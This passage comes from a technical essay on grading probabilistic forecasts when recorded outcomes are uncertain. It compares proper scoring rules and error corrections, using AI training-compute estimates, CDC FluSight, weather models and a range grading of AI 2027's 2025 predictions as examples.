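| Four weeks ahead | −0.89 | −0.84 | 5% |
| Start of the season | −0.39 | −0.33 | 6% |
| Week of the peak | −0.48 | −0.43 | 5% |
| Height of the peak | −0.62 | −0.59 | 3% |

All seven averages improved, although the adjustment used no new information about influenza. For forecasts one week ahead, the typical credited probability rose from 74% to 83%. In the study by Reich and colleagues, the best statistical models beat the best disease transmission models by only six percentage points one week ahead. That study covered more seasons and regions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that misreporting could change how closely matched teams rank.

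The adjusted forecasts would have been of little use to health officials. The one-week-ahead forecasts consisted of separate spikes with gaps between them, as if 2.5% and 3.5% were plausible but 3.0% was not.

Bracher strongly doubted that any team had deliberately exploited the rule. He was more concerned that teams could do so by accident, because forecasters often tune their models to the score a contest uses. *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts for seasonal influenza in the U.S.* describes a group of teams that combined their models into joint forecasts, tuning most of the individual models to the ordinary log score but the combinations to the lenient one. The teams didn't alter any forecasts to exploit the rule, and averaging ordinary forecasts limits how sharp any spikes can be, but the tuning could still have favoured overconfident models.

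Reich and colleagues had already acknowledged that the score was improper, citing a suggestion that the difference may be negligible in a large enough sample. Bracher's results for a full season of forecasts make that less reassuring. In their published reply to Bracher, Reich and colleagues focused on how useful different scores are in public health. Usefulness to officials is a good reason to publish the probability that each team placed within half a point of the outcome, but CDC could have published it without using it to rank teams. Bracher similarly recommended evaluating forecasts with a proper score and reporting simpler measures as a supplement.

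### What FluSight used afterwards

CDC changed the rule soon after the exchange, and from the 2019–20 season it counted only the bin that contained the outcome. In *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units*, Turtle, Riley and colleagues (2021) attribute the change to Bracher's work and the reply.

The new score still had a small flaw. The CDC replaced any score below −10 with −10, so that giving zero probability to the actual outcome once couldn't ruin a team's average. Bracher, Ray and colleagues point out in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* that this limit makes the score improper. A forecaster gains very slightly by reporting zero for any outcome with less than about a 1 in 8,000 chance, because the limit caps the penalty and the forecaster can move that probability to other outcomes. A grader who set the limit at −3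 to protect forecasters from bad records would make this gain much larger.

When FluSight resumed in 2021–22 after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, teams forecast hospital admissions for confirmed influenza, which *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts in a cost-loss situation* (2026) describes as a more valuable target. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024) used the weighted interval score, which grades a set of prediction intervals instead of probabilities for bins. A parallel COVID-19 project had adopted this format because case numbers varied too widely between places and weeks for a single set of bins, and compute questions have the same problem.

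*A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten seasons using both kinds of score. For the 2014–15 to 2019–20 seasons, it converted average log scores back into probabilities. For 2021–22 to 2024–25, it used a log-transformed relative weighted interval score, which compares each model with the others and with a simple baseline. Accuracy is hard to compare across the two periods because the target and the score both changed, but CDC's combined forecast ranked among the best in every season.

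CDC has also adopted the separation that Bracher had proposed. Its *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* ranks models by relative weighted interval score and separately reports how often their intervals contained the outcome. Nine models had 95% intervals that contained it more than 90% of the time, a result that officials can understand as easily as the old tolerance score.

### Fixed bands and wider bins

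The simplest proper way to allow tolerance is to ask for the probability that the record will fall within a stated band. The forecaster in the running example, whose distribution has mean 27.1 and standard deviation 0.2 on the log10 scale, would give an 82% probability that the record falls between 5 × 10^26 and 2 × 10^27 FLOP. The recorded value of 8 × 10^26 and the true value of 1.2 × 10^27 are both inside that band, so the Brier score is 0.03 with either. Because this is an ordinary yes-or-no question, forecasters have no reason to misreport.

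But the grader must choose the band. If forecasters could choose its centre and then state their probability, they could centre it on an implausible value such as 10^20 FLOP, report 0% and get a perfect Brier score. A band around a simple extrapolation of the trend would avoid this.

Wider bins work in a similar way. If each bin covers an order of magnitude, forecasters get the same score wherever the record falls within it. The bins don't overlap, so the probability in each one counts toward only one outcome. Under the lenient FluSight rule for dates, the probability in each bin counted toward three outcomes, so forecasters could improve their expected score by moving probability to the middle.

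Like thresholds, fixed bands and bins have edges where a small error can change the outcome. Wider bins have fewer edges but make the score less informative. If each bin spans an order of magnitude, the log score can't distinguish a forecaster who expects 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP from one who expects 8 × 10^27.

### The interval score

A forecaster can instead give intervals, and the grader can penalise misses by their distance. For a central interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, Bracher and colleagues give the interval score for an outcome y as

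- u − l, if y is inside the interval
- (u − l) + (2/α)(l − y), if y is below it
- (u − l) + (2/α)(y − u), if y is above it

Lower scores are better. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2 and each unit of distance between the interval and an outcome outside it adds 10 to the score. If a forecaster lowers the bottom of the interval slightly, each unit of extra width adds 1 to the score but also subtracts 10 if the outcome is below the interval. The change therefore improves the expected score only if the chance of such an outcome is more than 10%. Forecasters do best by setting the lower end where they think the outcome has a 10% chance of being below it, and the upper end where they think it has a 10% chance of being above it.

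The interval score includes a kind of tolerance, because the score is the same wherever the outcome falls within the interval. Forecasters can get more tolerance by reporting a wider interval, but the score penalizes them for the extra width. A tolerance band chosen by the grader carries no such penalty.

The weighted interval score combines K intervals with the median, m:

WIS = [½|y − m| + Σ(α/2) × (interval score)]/(K + ½)

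With many evenly spaced intervals, the score approaches the CRPS. The COVID-19 project used 11 intervals, but two are enough to show the calculation. The running example below gives all values as base-10 logarithms and uses a record of 26.903.

| Part of the forecast | Value | In FLOP | Score before weighting | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 27.100 | 1.26 × 10^27 | 0.197 | 0.5 | 0.098 |
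| 50% interval | 26.965 to 27.235 | 9.2 × 10^26 to 1.7 × 10^27 | 0.270 + 4 × 0.062 = 0.518 | 0.25 | 0.129 |
| 80% interval | 26.844 to 27.356 | 7.0 × 10^26 to 2.3 × 10^27 | 0.513 | 0.1 | 0.051 |

The contributions add up to 0.279, and dividing by 2.5 gives a weighted interval score of 0.112. The score against the true value would be 0.052. These are close to the CRPS values of 0.12 and 0.05 for the full distribution.

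Whether to take logarithms depends on which errors matter. Bracher and colleagues defend the natural scale for epidemics, because forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur is a worse mistake than forecasting 2 when 4 occur. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, argue for scoring after a transformation such as the logarithm. The logarithm is better for compute because errors are multiplicative and the largest models would otherwise dominate any average. The score remains proper because the logarithm of the recorded value is also a quantity to forecast.

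Bracher and colleagues also tested whether the weighted interval score could provide the leniency that FluSight's organisers had wanted from their tolerance. They compared the average scores of 26 models from the 2016–17 contest under several rules. The weighted interval score agreed very closely with the lenient log score and less closely with the ordinary one. Two models did well on the first two scores but exceptionally badly on the ordinary log score, because their forecasts were roughly right but much too confident. Organisers can therefore use the weighted interval score to get most of the leniency they want without rewarding misreporting.

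### How much a small shift in the record matters

A grader who expects errors in the record should know how much each score would change if the record were slightly different. The next table shows how the scores for the same forecast change when the record is lowered by 0.1 orders of magnitude, or about 21%, from three starting points. The bins are half an order of magnitude wide, as in the three-bin example.

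| Score | Record falls from 1.12 × 10^27 to 8.9 × 10^26 | From 7.9 × 10^26 to 6.3 × 10^26 | From 3.5 × 10^26 to 2.8 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score for "at least 10^27" | 0.38 worse | No change | No change |
| Log score with bins | 0.78 worse | No change | 5.43 worse |
| Log score without bins | 0.25 worse | 0.63 worse | 1.50 worse |
| Interval score, 80% interval | No change | 0.44 worse | 1.00 worse |
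| Weighted interval score, two intervals | 0.03 worse | 0.08 worse | 0.10 worse |
| CRPS | 0.04 worse | 0.08 worse | 0.10 worse |

The scores have different units, so the differences along each row matter more than those between rows. The log score with bins changes only when the record crosses a bin edge, as the Brier score does at its threshold, but the change can be very large if the forecaster considered the next bin very unlikely. Without bins, the log score has no jumps, but for a normal forecast it becomes steadily more sensitive to changes in the record as the record moves away from the forecast's centre. Halving the forecast's standard deviation would make the score four times as sensitive at any given distance from the centre.

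Like the CRPS, the weighted interval score can't change by more than the record does, so these two scores are the safest choice when the record may be wrong. Outside its interval, a single interval score changes by 2/α for each unit of change in the record, so with a 98% interval it changes 100 times as fast as the CRPS can.

This robustness has a drawback. Bracher and colleagues compare a forecast with mean 60 and standard deviation 31 with a narrower one that has mean 80 and standard deviation 27. If the outcome is 190, the first gets a slightly better log score because its wider spread made 190 less surprising. The second gets a better weighted interval score, 87.8 against 103.9 (lower is better), because it was closer. Someone planning hospital beds would have been better prepared with the second forecast. But where one badly overconfident forecast could do serious harm, Bracher and colleagues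 think the log score may be more appropriate.

### Compute, efficiency and benchmark questions

For training compute, the CRPS or weighted interval score on log values suits most questions that rely on outside estimates. The log score is reasonable when the developer has published a figure, because a surprising recorded value is then more likely to mean that the forecaster was overconfident than that the estimate was wrong. If a law or policy depends on a particular threshold, such as 10^26 FLOP, the question should ask for the probability of reaching it, despite the Brier score's weakness near the threshold.

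Forecasts of algorithmic efficiency should also use logarithms. The yearly gains estimated by Ho and colleagues (2.7-fold) and Gundlach and colleagues (2.1-fold) differ by 0.11 on the log10 scale. Suppose a forecast is centred on 2.7-fold with a standard deviation of 0.05 on that scale. Switching from the first source to the second would worsen its log score by 2.4 but its CRPS by only 0.07, so the log score would mostly depend on which study the grader had chosen.

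If the grader scored the halving time instead, one question about a period of slow progress could dominate a forecaster's average. If the yearly gain fell from 1.10-fold to 1.05-fold, the halving time would rise from about 87 months to 170, but the outcome on the log scale would change by only 0.02.

Forecasts of benchmark scores are usually better graded in percentage points, since a logarithm would treat a rise from 2% to 4% as equal to one from 40% to 80%. The revision of the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% could have changed a forecast's CRPS by at most 6.3 points, whereas it would have moved the result into a different bin if the bins had an edge at 70%. Close to 100%, percentage points hide real differences, because a model that scores 99% fails half as often as one that scores 98%. A grader could use the logarithm of the failure rate for such high scores, but a model that scores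 99% on a 500-task benchmark has failed only five tasks, so if one of those tasks was faulty, correcting it would change the failure rate by a fifth.

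## Correcting a score for error in the outcome

*Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error* (Ferro, 2017) identifies two problems with applying a proper scoring rule to an estimated outcome. Forecasters who are worse at predicting the truth can get better scores, and scores can change with the quality of the data even if the forecasters' skill stays the same.

The second problem shows up in coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside forecasters' intervals. Suppose a forecaster's forecasts are normal and their 90% intervals contain the true value 90% of the time. Each interval extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of its centre. If the measurement error is as large as the forecaster's uncertainty, the recorded values scatter around the forecasts √2 times as widely as the true values do. The interval then extends only 1.645/√2, or about 1.16, of these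 wider standard deviations either side, and contains the recorded value about 76% of the time. A grader who didn't allow for the measurement error would call this forecaster overconfident.

In the running example, the forecaster's uncertainty is 0.2 orders of magnitude and the error in the records is 0.30, so 90% intervals that accurately reflect the forecaster's uncertainty contain only 63% of the records. If developers began to publish figures accurate to within 30% nine times in ten, coverage would rise to 88%, and the forecaster would seem much better calibrated even though only the data had improved.

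A rival forecaster illustrates the first problem. Its distributions have the same centres as this forecaster's but a standard deviation of 0.36, which is right for the recorded value but nearly twice what it should be for the true value.

| Average score | Honest forecast, standard deviation 0.20 | Widened forecast, standard deviation 0.36 |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS against the true value (lower is better) | 0.113 | 0.126 |
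| CRPS against the record | 0.218 | 0.205 |
| Log score against the true value (higher is better) | 0.19 | −0.06 |
| Log score against the record | −0.96 | −0.41 |

The honest forecaster wins on both scores when forecasts are graded against the true outcomes, but loses on both when they are graded against the recorded outcomes. Adding more questions graded against recorded outcomes would only make the grader more confident in the wrong ranking.

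### Blurring the forecast

The simplest remedy is to add the measurement error to the forecast before scoring it. The forecaster gives a distribution for the true value, the grader works out the distribution this implies for the recorded value, and the scoring rule compares that wider distribution with the recorded value. In the running example, this raises the honest forecast's standard deviation from 0.20 to 0.36 and the widened forecast's to 0.47. The honest forecast then regains the lead, with an average CRPS of 0.205 against 0.209 for the widened one.

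Yes-or-no questions work the same way. Let a be the false-yes rate, the chance of a recorded Yes when the true answer is No, and b the false-no rate, the chance of a recorded No when the true answer is Yes. A forecast f for the truth becomes

a + (1 − a − b) × f

for the record. If both rates are 0.2, a forecast of 70% becomes 62%.

It may seem equivalent to blur the outcome instead, by replacing the recorded value with a distribution around it and comparing the forecast with that. Friederichs and Thorarinsdottir proposed a CRPS of this kind in 2012, and Brehmer and Gneiting show that it is improper. They prove that, for a forecaster who believes the record has distribution Q, the expected score of a forecast P is

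CRPS of P against (Q plus the error) − a constant

The constant doesn't depend on the forecast, and the CRPS is proper, so the forecaster does best by reporting Q plus the error. But Q describes the record and already includes the error, so the best report counts it twice. In the running example, that report has a standard deviation of 0.47, and its 90% interval extends a factor of 6 either way, compared with a factor of 2.1 for the forecaster's honest interval for the true value. Brehmer and Gneiting find that blurring the outcome causes the same fault under any other proper score.

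Blurring the forecast solves Ferro's first problem but not the second. An honest forecaster's average CRPS would still fall from 0.205 to 0.119 if developers began to publish accurate figures. The grader can therefore compare forecasters who answered the same questions, but cannot compare one year's forecasters with the next year's if the accuracy of the data changed in between.

### Ferro's correction

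Ferro's own solution is to change the score so that its average, over all the records that a given truth could produce, equals the score against that truth. For a yes-or-no question, let S(yes) and S(no) be the ordinary scores of a forecast, and C(yes) and C(no) the corrected scores to use when the record is Yes or No. The corrected scores must satisfy

- (1 − b) × C(yes) + b × C(no) = S(yes), for when the true answer is Yes
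- a × C(yes) + (1 − a) × C(no) = S(no), for when the true answer is No

Solving these two equations gives

C(yes) = [(1 − a) × S(yes) − b × S(no)]/(1 − a − b)

C(no) = [(1 − b) × S(no) − a × S(yes)]/(1 − a − b)

A forecast of 0.7 has ordinary Brier scores of 0.09 for a Yes and 0.49 for a No. With both error rates at 0.2, these become

C(yes) = (0.8 × 0.09 − 0.2 × 0.49)/0.6 = −0.04

C(no) = (0.8 × 0.49 − 0.2 × 0.09)/0.6 = 0.62

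If the true answer is Yes, the grader records Yes 80% of the time and No 20% of the time, so the average corrected score is 0.8 × (−0.043) + 0.2 × 0.623 = 0.09, the score the forecast would get without grading error.

A corrected Brier score can be negative, so it can't be read as a squared distance. The correction also doesn't help a forecaster on the question that was graded wrongly. In the running example, the forecaster gave 70% to something that was true but that the grader recorded as No, and the correction raises the penalty from 0.49 to 0.62. The correction compensates for this on other questions, so only averages of corrected scores are meaningful.

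Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, use the same formula with any strictly proper score. They also show that the correction is impossible when a + b = 1, because the recorded outcome is then independent of the truth. The variance grows as a + b approaches 1, because the gap between the two corrected scores is the uncorrected gap divided by 1 − a − b. The gap is 1.7 times as wide when both rates are 0.2 and 5 times as wide when both are 0.4.

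Because of the extra variance, a grader needs many more questions. If one forecaster gives an honest and accurate 70% on every question and a rival always says 50%, the first leads by an average of 0.04 in Brier score when both are scored against the truth.

| False-yes and false-no rates | Questions needed for the expected lead to reach two standard errors |
|---|---|
| 0 | 84 |
| 0.2 | 260 |
| 0.3 | 610 |
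| 0.4 | 2,500 |

With the Brier score and constant error rates, blurring the forecasts takes as many questions as Ferro's correction and ranks forecasters identically, because the difference between two blurred forecasts' scores is always (1 − a − b)² times the difference between their corrected scores. Ferro's correction has the advantage that its averages stay on the same scale when the data improve.

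For numerical outcomes, Ferro corrects the Dawid–Sebastiani score, which depends only on a forecast's mean and variance. Naveau and Bessac write out the corresponding version of the log score for normal forecasts and normal errors. If s is the forecast's standard deviation and σ is the error's, the grader adds

σ²/(2s²)

to the log score. This adds 1.16 for the honest forecaster in the first table and 0.35 for the widened one, which restores their averages to 0.19 and −0.06, the same as against the truth. But the bonus grows rapidly as forecasts become narrower. A forecaster who reported a standard deviation of 0.05 would get a bonus of 18, along with a severe penalty for most records. Such a forecast does badly on average, but in a contest with a handful of questions it could win by luck.

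### Error rates that vary with the forecast

Ferro's correction with fixed rates assumes that, once the truth is known, the forecast gives no further information about whether the record is wrong. Threshold questions about compute violate that assumption. If a model's true compute is 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP and the error is 0.30, an estimate has a 40% chance of falling below 10^27. If its true compute is 5 × 10^27, the chance is 1%. Forecasters tend to give probabilities near 50% in cases like the first and near 100% in cases like the second, so a single false-no rate would overcorrect the forecasts near 100% and undercorrect those near 50%.

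*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) has this problem in its comparison of AI weather models with a leading physics-based one on record-breaking heat. One of its two reference datasets contained 622,799 record-breaking cases for 2022 and the other 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. If the second dataset is correct, the first has a false-no rate of 60%. The ranking also depended on the dataset. The AI models had better Brier scores against the second, while the physics-based model did better against the first for record-breaking heat three days ahead.

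Wessel and colleagues therefore estimated separate error rates for ten ranges of forecast probability, a method from Ramon (2023), *Uncertainties in the observational reference*. With corrected scores, the AI models scored better whichever dataset served as the truth. This is good evidence that the disagreement between datasets had caused the reversal, though the comparison can't detect errors that the two datasets share. Wessel and colleagues treat the corrected score as unreliable when 1 − a − b is less than 0.05.

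This version of the correction is unbiased but no longer proper, because a forecaster's report affects which error rates the grader applies. That matters little for weather models that nobody tuned to the corrected score, but human forecasters who knew the rates could exploit them. The method also needs a large sample. Splitting the 25 or 50 questions of a typical AI forecasting contest into ten ranges would leave only a few in each.

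### Finding the error rates

The grader needs values for a and b. *Incorporating misclassification error in skill assessment* takes them from gold-standard data or expert opinion. For compute, the closest thing to gold-standard data is the models whose developers disclosed it. In Epoch AI's test of imputation, which used seven disclosed values, the error was 0.36 orders of magnitude. The error may differ for models whose compute is undisclosed, because their developers may train differently.

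Mistakes in the assumed error rates give forecasters a reason to misreport. Suppose the grader assumes that both rates are 0.2. If both are really 0.3, a forecaster who believes 70% gets the best expected score by reporting 63%. If both are really 0.1, the best report is 77%. One-sided errors move the best report much further from the forecaster's belief, even when the grader has the average of the two rates right and is wrong only about the direction of the errors. If the estimates are all too low, so that 40% of true Yes answers become No and no true No becomes Yes, the best report falls to 37%.

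When there are no gold-standard data, Liu and Chen estimate the error rates from how often different people's reports agree. They use the share of reports that are Yes, the chance that two people both report Yes on a question, and the chance that three people all do. If 60% of true answers are Yes and everyone has error rates of 0.2, these are 56%, 40% and 31%. A grader who knows whether Yes or No is the more common true answer can calculate the error rates from these three percentages. *Replication Markets* (2020), which discusses forecasts of whether research results will replicate, uses a related method to estimate a stand-in for the missing outcome, and that stand-in's error rates, from all participants' predictions. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) notes that, under the method's assumptions, the estimated rates converge on the true ones as the numbers of forecasters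 and questions grow.

The equations depend on the assumption that people's mistakes are independent given the true value, which is a poor assumption for compute. If three databases copied the same estimate, they would always agree, and the equations would give an error rate of zero even if the estimate was wrong. If analysts made their own estimates but shared an assumption about utilization, the equations would still understate the error rate, but by less.

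Shared errors also make a correction fail when its rates are right only on average. A grader might know that analysts are equally likely to be overestimating or underestimating utilization, and set a and b accordingly. But in any one batch of questions the analysts are making only one of these errors, so the mistakes don't cancel. The grader can guard against this only by repeating the calculation under each assumption and checking whether the ranking of forecasters changes.

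### Averaging over the probable true values

The third remedy works backwards from the record. Bessac and Naveau (2021), in *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations*, calculate how likely each true value is, given the record, and average the ordinary score over those values. On a yes-or-no question, if q is the probability that the true answer is Yes, the score is

q × S(yes) + (1 − q) × S(no)

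In the running example, a record of 8 × 10^26 FLOP with an error of a factor of 10 gives a 44% chance that the true answer is Yes. A forecast of 0.7 then scores 0.44 × 0.09 + 0.56 × 0.49 = 0.31, and a forecast of 0.3 scores 0.44 × 0.49 + 0.56 × 0.09 = 0.27. The table compares these scores with those from the other methods, using error rates of 0.2 for the first two remedies.

| Brier score when the record is No | Forecast of 0.7 | Forecast of 0.3 |
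|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Blurred forecast | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Ferro's correction | 0.62 | −0.04 |
| Average over the probable truth | 0.31 | 0.27 |

Averaging nearly eliminates the gap between the two forecasters, which seems right when the evidence barely favours either answer. With the Brier score, the average is (f − q)² + q(1 − q), where f is the forecast and q is the probability that the answer is yes. The second term is the same for everyone, so averaging ranks forecasters the same way as resolving the question to a probability of 0.44 and squaring each forecaster's distance from it.

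The method is only as accurate as q. The estimate of 44% uses only the record and its error, which assumes that every true value was equally plausible beforehand. If the grader instead starts from the running example's forecast distribution and updates it on the same record, q is 66%. The forecast of 0.7 then scores 0.22 and the forecast of 0.3 scores 0.36, so the ranking reverses. Taking the starting distribution from one of the competitors therefore nearly decides the winner in advance.

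Leaving out the starting distribution also causes a problem, because averaging the CRPS over a normal distribution centred on the record gives, apart from a constant, the blurred-outcome score that Brehmer and Gneiting proved improper. Bessac and Naveau avoid this by combining the record with a distribution for the true values, which in weather forecasting can come from decades of past observations. There is no such history for AI compute, and an extrapolated trend is a weaker substitute.

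The judge's probabilities also have to be well calibrated, meaning that about 44% of the questions to which the judge assigns 44% should have a true answer of Yes. Calibration isn't enough if a forecaster knows something that the judge doesn't. Suppose a forecaster says 70% on many questions that the judge later puts at 44%, and the true answer is Yes for 70% of them. The forecaster deserves an average Brier score of 0.21 but gets 0.31. The judge should therefore have at least as much evidence as the forecasters had. The judge must also not see the forecasts, because a judge swayed by the consensus would reward whoever was closest to it.

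Naveau and Bessac prove that, if the probabilities are sound, the averaged score has the same mean as Ferro's correction and a variance that is never higher. In a simulation with 1,000 outcomes per test, Bessac and Naveau tested whether the log score could distinguish a perfect forecast from flawed ones. Averaged scores did about as well as scores against the truth. With ordinary scores against noisy data, the test rejected the perfect forecast too often, and more often as the noise increased.

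They also applied the method to a month of hourly wind speeds at a station in Wisconsin, where it brought the mean scores closer to their ideal values and reduced their variance. This example gives only limited support, because the ideal values came from the same fitted distribution that the correction used. The simulation likewise assumed that the grader knew the exact distributions of the truth and the error. Adding more questions reduces random variation but doesn't correct a bad starting distribution.

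For a small set of important compute questions, averaging is probably the most useful of the three remedies, since a panel can examine each case and explain the probability it assigns. Ferro's correction is better for hundreds of similar questions with well-measured error rates, because nobody has to judge each case.

### Predicting the truth or the record

Ordinary proper scores favour good forecasts of the observations over good forecasts of the truth. Ferro regards this as a defect, which it is only if the grader asked about the truth. If the question in the running example is about Epoch AI's figure, the forecaster's 61% already allows for Epoch AI's error, and an ordinary Brier score is correct. Blurring the forecast as well would count the error twice. Ferro's correction would be just as inappropriate, since it rewards people for giving 69%, the probability for the truth.

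Scoring against the record needs no assumptions about the size of the error, but it lets forecasters improve their scores by learning the source's systematic errors. Wessel and colleagues found that a version of the AI weather model GenCast trained on the first reference dataset beat the physics-based model when scored against that dataset but came last when scored against the second. The models trained on the second dataset lost most of their advantage in mountainous areas when scored against the first, which smooths out mountain temperatures. Similarly, a forecaster who had studied how Epoch AI imputes compute could beat one who knew more about what developers were building.

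Wessel and colleagues checked their conclusion against 5,778 weather stations, which none of the AI models had trained on directly, and the newer AI models again scored best. Both reference datasets use the station data, so this wasn't a fully independent test, but it required fewer assumptions than the statistical correction. A grader who can find a second source with different errors should score against both sources before trying to correct either. For example, hardware evidence could be the second source for a model whose compute Epoch AI imputed from benchmarks.

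A grader can ask forecasters for two probabilities, one for the recorded outcome and one for the true outcome. The grader can then score the first in the ordinary way and the second with a correction for error in the record, without waiting for the developer to disclose anything. From the difference between the two probabilities, such as 61% and 69%, the grader can also infer how much error the forecaster expects and check whether that is reasonable.

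### Testing whether one forecaster is better

Sometimes the grader doesn't need an accurate score for anyone, only to know which of two forecasters is better. Measurement error can then cancel out. For two point forecasts f and g of a true value x, with a recorded value of x + e, the difference in squared error is

(f − x − e)² − (g − x − e)² = (f − x)² − (g − x)² − 2e(f − g)

The last term averages zero if nobody could have predicted the error when the forecasts were made. The expected difference is therefore the same whether the forecasts are scored against the recorded value or the true one, and the grader doesn't need to know how large the error is.

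Economists rely on this result because they often have only a proxy for the quantity they forecast. In 2011, Patton worked out which measures of forecast error keep two forecasts in the right order when the proxy is noisy but unbiased. He was studying the volatility of financial returns, which nobody observes directly. Hoga and Dimitriadis (2021), in *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error*, also require the size of the expected difference in measured error to stay the same. They prove that each requirement leads to the same class of measures, which includes squared error, and that these measures work only for forecasts of the mean.

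Forecasts of the median do not have this protection. Suppose the leading model's true compute has a 60% chance of being 5 × 10^26 FLOP and a 40% chance of being 5 × 10^27. One forecaster gives the median, 5 × 10^26, and another gives the mean on the log scale, 1.3 × 10^27.

| Average error, in orders of magnitude | Median forecast | Mean forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error against the true value | 0.40 | 0.48 |
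| Absolute error against a record with an error of 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Squared error against the true value | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Squared error against the same record | 0.49 | 0.33 |

The measurement error reverses the ranking by absolute error, but it adds 0.09 to both squared errors, so the gap between them stays at 0.16. Hoga and Dimitriadis prove that no assumption about the proxy, except that it has no measurement error, would preserve the ranking of forecasts of medians or other quantiles. They advise extreme caution in reading published comparisons of inflation and GDP forecasts that used absolute error.

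This is awkward for AI forecasting, because the weighted interval score is built from quantiles. A small error in the record can change that score only slightly, but over many questions the wrong forecaster can still get the better score, as happened with the CRPS in the first table. A grader who uses either score for compute should also compare the squared errors of the forecasters' means. The means must be on the log scale if the errors average zero there. On the ordinary scale, an error of 0.30 orders of magnitude then makes records 28% too high on average.

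The Brier score is also a squared error, but yes-or-no questions still need a correction because errors in their recorded outcomes rarely average zero. If the record is wrong 20% of the time whether or not the event happens, an event with a 70% probability is recorded as happening 62% of the time, so the uncorrected score favours a forecaster who says 62% over one who says 70%.

To test the difference between two forecasters, the grader subtracts one's score from the other's on each question, then divides the average difference by its standard error. Measurement error makes the differences noisier even when it doesn't bias their average. With squared-error scoring, it adds noise with a standard deviation of 2σ|f − g| to the difference on each question. If forecasts f and g are half an order of magnitude apart and σ is 0.30, that is 0.30 per question, or 0.06 in an average over 25 questions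 with independent errors. Hoga and Dimitriadis show that a more accurate proxy always makes the test more powerful.

They demonstrate this with professional forecasts of US GDP growth, which ought to be more accurate one quarter ahead than two or four quarters ahead. Official statisticians estimate growth from spending and, separately, from income, and a third measure combines the two. The combined measure is more precise, and it gave more convincing evidence that the one-quarter forecasts were better. Later revisions of the spending figure gave similar results. A grader of compute forecasts who finds no significant difference between two forecasters should therefore keep their answers and repeat the test when developers disclose more.

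## Grading a published set of forecasts

A grader who cannot reliably correct the records can still show how much a verdict depends on them. The grader gives each uncertain outcome a range, grades the forecast at both ends, and calls it undecided if the two grades differ. With h hits and u undecided forecasts out of n, the overall hit rate then lies between h/n and (h + u)/n. The grader should also recalculate this rate under other reasonable weights and exclusions, because these can change it as much as the records do.

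If the ranges are 90% intervals, a threshold verdict that is the same at both ends of the range has at most about a 5% chance of being wrong. The highest and lowest possible totals are unlikely if the errors are independent, but a shared error could push every undecided forecast the same way.

### Five predictions from AI 2027

On 3 April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed story of how AI might reach superintelligence, with many numerical predictions. They considered 2027 the most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but their medians were somewhat later, so progress slower than the scenario doesn't by itself contradict what they believed.

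*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the first nine months of the AI 2027 scenario with what happened. The AI Futures Project produced both the scenario and the comparison. The table applies range grading to five of the scenario's claims.

| Prediction | Range of outcomes | Low end | High end | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% to 80% | Miss | Miss | Miss |
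| Leading company at $18 billion annualised revenue in late 2025 | $19 billion to $21 billion | Hit | Hit | Hit |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion by June 2025 | $300 billion in April, $500 billion in October | Miss | Miss | Miss |
| Public model trained with 10^27 FLOP by late 2025 | 1.6 × 10^26 to 1.6 × 10^27 | Miss | Hit | Undecided |
| 80% time horizon on schedule | 0.66 to 1.04 times the predicted pace | Miss | Hit | Undecided |

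The hit rate is therefore between 20% and 60%. On SWE-bench Verified, the AI Futures Project uses a score of 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1, while *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) reports 80% for the same model, presumably from a different test setup, but the forecast misses with either score. The revenue range allows for a 5% error in a figure of about $20 billion, and the compute range allows for an error of about a factor of 3 in Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest known training run.

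The last row, METR's 80% time horizon, is undecided for another reason. This measure requires an 80% success rate instead of 50%. The AI Futures Project had shared a graph of the predicted horizon that contained an error. Progress was 0.66 times as fast as that graph predicted, but 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from the underlying model. Better measurement of the outcome wouldn't settle the grade, because the doubt is about what the forecast was. A grader should save the forecast as well as the data.

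The compute forecast also has a smaller ambiguity. The scenario describes 10^28 FLOP as a thousand times GPT-4's compute, but it gives GPT-4's compute as 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which makes the ratio 500.

### The pace of progress multiplier

The AI Futures Project didn't mainly count hits and misses. It estimated a "pace of progress" for each prediction, where 1 means that reality is keeping up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast. For a quantity that rises steadily, this amounts to

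pace = months the scenario took to reach the current value / months reality took

For example, OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion when the scenario came out and had reached $500 billion by October 2025, six months later. In the scenario, it reached that value in June, after two to three months, so the actual pace was between 0.33 and 0.5 times the scenario's pace. The graders' figure was 0.44.

A pace multiplier preserves information that a hit-or-miss grade loses, but it is very sensitive to error early on. The scenario had SWE-bench Verified scores rising 13 points, from 72% to 85%, in a few months. If the predicted rise was steady, a score of 74.5% means progress at 2.5/13, or 0.19, times the predicted pace, and a score of 80% means 0.62 times. A difference in test setup can therefore more than triple the measured pace, even though both scores miss the forecast 85%.

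### What an error is worth in months

For compute, an error by a factor of k corresponds to

months = 12 × log(k)/log(g)

where g is yearly growth. At 4.5-fold growth, a factor of 3 is worth 12 × 0.477/0.653, or about nine months. Dividing by the time since the scenario's publication gives the effect on the multiplier.

| Error in the record | Months of progress | Effect on the pace after 9 months | After 21 months |
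|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.3 | 2.1 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Factor of 2 | 5.5 | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| Factor of 3 | 8.8 | 0.97 | 0.42 |
| Factor of 10 | 18.4 | 2.04 | 0.87 |
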